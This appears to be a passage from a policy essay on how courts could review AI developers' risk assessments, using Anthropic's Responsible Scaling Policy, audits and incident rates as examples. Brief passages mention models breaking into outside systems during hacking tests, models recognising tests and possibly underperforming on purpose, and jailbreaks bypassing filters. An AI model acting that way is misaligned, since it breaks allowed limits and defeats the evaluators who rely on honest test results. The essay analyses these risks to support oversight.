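The glyphosate judges held the EPA to its own guidelines, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its list of changes says the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

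Under the old wording, the company would have struggled to say that the threshold was still some way off. The change may be sensible, since even a good encyclopedia helps attackers somewhat, and a threshold that nearly everything crosses is useless. But the timing is suspicious, and critics such as thezvi think a developer should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when one of its models is about to break it.

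An agency in this position would have to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. Anthropic acknowledged the change in a section of its report. A judge could then ask whether the reason was new evidence about how attackers work or the latest model's test results. SB 53 may not require an answer, because a developer that rewrites its framework and then follows the new version has arguably complied. A developer could reduce the suspicion that it changed the threshold to suit the model by publishing results under both the old and new thresholds for a year or so.

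The framework contains other rules that a court could check more easily. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, covers what a risk report must contain, what the company may redact, and how it selects outside reviewers and gives them access.

### Where reactors and chemicals stop being a guide

The courts in the older cases assumed that assessors can learn from past failures. Reactor engineers have records of failed pumps and broken pipes, and toxicologists can count tumors. There is almost nothing to count for AI-assisted biological attacks. Anthropic (2026) described some biological misuse in a September report on activity it had disrupted since December 2025, but it chose the most notable cases, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

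Even where a count exists, it may be hard to interpret. After Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, or about one in 47,000. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asks which models, dates and kinds of test those runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. If only 1,000 of the runs gave a model a realistic chance to break in, the meaningful rate would be about one in 330.

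AI models also change much faster than reactors. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, keeping the biology safeguards from Fable 5 and acknowledging "some uncertainty" in its judgment of the new model's biological risk. It released Fable 5.2 on November 9, less than three months after the report. A typical NEPA suit takes about two years, and a developer may replace the disputed model several times before it ends. Reviewing the developer's method can still be useful if the developer uses the same method for each model. Judges reviewed the EPA's air standards this way over several decades.

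A third difference is that a model, unlike a chemical, may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The nearest older example is Volkswagen's diesel software, which detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Investigators exposed it by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Developers can similarly compare a model's test results with its behavior in ordinary use, but they can't safely check biological weapons tests by letting the public try to make a weapon. On misalignment, the August report acknowledges the limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The same problem could affect biology tests if a model deliberately did worse on them.

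Unlike earthquakes, attackers adapt. According to Anthropic, sophisticated groups know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The filter example was based on a steady failure rate, but someone who finds a reliable jailbreak can use it a thousand times and share it. Courts faced this difficulty with attacks on nuclear plants, and the Ninth Circuit's answer was to examine how attackers might get in, even without a probability of attack. Anthropic's argument mostly fits that approach.

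The last difficulty is secrecy. A full description of which biology questions get past a filter would help attackers, so some redaction is clearly justified. But Anthropic withheld an entire appendix of the February report, and in August it withheld an incident that Claude, in its review, considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published a less specific version. Secrecy can change the procedure, but it doesn't excuse skipping the analysis, as the Ninth Circuit held in a case about nuclear security. In a lawsuit, a judge can read sensitive evidence privately or restrict it to a few lawyers and experts. The public can't see what a company withholds, so the published report should at least indicate what kind of evidence is missing and whether it made the risk look higher or lower.

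The courts' questions are still useful despite these differences. Checking whether a company considered every route to its models doesn't require a long accident record. The differences mainly weaken numerical claims and make it more important to ask how a company would notice that it was wrong.

### Giving courts something firmer to review

Some researchers want AI developers to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers created for reactors and other complex machines. An assessor lists the events that could start an accident, follows each one through the safeguards that might stop it, and gives every branch a probability. The assessor then adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in disaster to get the total risk. Anthropic's three steps to a biological catastrophe are a very simple version of this method.

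The method is useful to a court mainly because it exposes the assumptions. A challenger can dispute the 5% to 20% chance of release, and the company must then defend that figure instead of the word "low". The method also shows which assumption matters most.

Many of the numbers in such a diagram would be guesses. Anthropic's high estimate is 400 times its low one, and a more elaborate diagram would not narrow that range without better data. A more capable model could also raise the chances of several steps at once, so an assessor who adjusted only one would understate the risk. The diagram would also omit any route that nobody thought of, such as a contractor platform without filters. According to thezvi, weapons may have a fixed set of bottlenecks that assessors can list, so missed routes may be a less severe problem for weapons than for AI systems acting on their own.

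Judges might also trust a precise figure too much. The method is therefore worth requiring if the developer publishes ranges, gives the source of each number, and marks which ones are guesses. A court should use it to test the reasoning, not to decide whether one in 50 is better than one in 60.

Independent audits address a different weakness, that the company assesses its own work. An auditor's value depends heavily on access. A reviewer who read only the February report could not have discovered the unfiltered platforms, because the report didn't mention them. But an auditor who could send test questions through every route to the models might have found the gap in a day. METR expects better access in future because Anthropic has announced new terms for independent evaluators.

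The company usually chooses its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Few organizations have the necessary skills, and those that do often share staff, methods and assumptions with the developers. Anthropic's policy now lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve its choice of reviewers, which helps a little, but selection by a regulator or from a court-approved list would be more independent.

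A 2026 proposal would go further and have courts defer to a developer's decision once an independent auditor had reviewed it. This would give developers a strong reason to pay for serious audits, and judges would not have to settle technical disputes they are poorly equipped to resolve. It would also reward companies for careful work before an accident, when that work can still prevent one.

But a private auditor, like the company itself, lacks the legal authority and public accountability that justify courts' deference to an agency. Developers could also seek out a lenient auditor, and people injured by a model might then lose in court because of a review they had no chance to dispute.

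A weaker rule would keep most of the benefit. A court could presume that an audited decision was reasonable if the auditor had full access, the company could not veto the findings, and the company answered each criticism in writing. A plaintiff could still overcome the presumption with specific evidence, such as proof that the auditor never tested a route to the model. METR found that the February report did not adequately support one of its conclusions. Under the same rule, a company that ignores a finding like that should have to explain why to a judge.

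| Judicial test | What a developer's document would need to show |
|---|---|
| Harms covered | Every known route to the model and to serious harm, with a reason for each one left out |
| Forward look | Which models, filters and dates it covers, and which changes require a new assessment |
| Probability and consequence | A range for each, with and without the model, and a definition of labels such as "low" |
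| Fit between tests and real use | How the test differs from a real attack, and how many independent trials support the result |
| Safeguards as support | Evidence that each safeguard works on every route, and what happens to the risk if it fails |
| Answers to outside reviewers | What each reviewer could see, what they criticized, and what the company changed or why it did not |
| Consistency with the framework | The result under the current rules and, after a recent change, under the old ones too |
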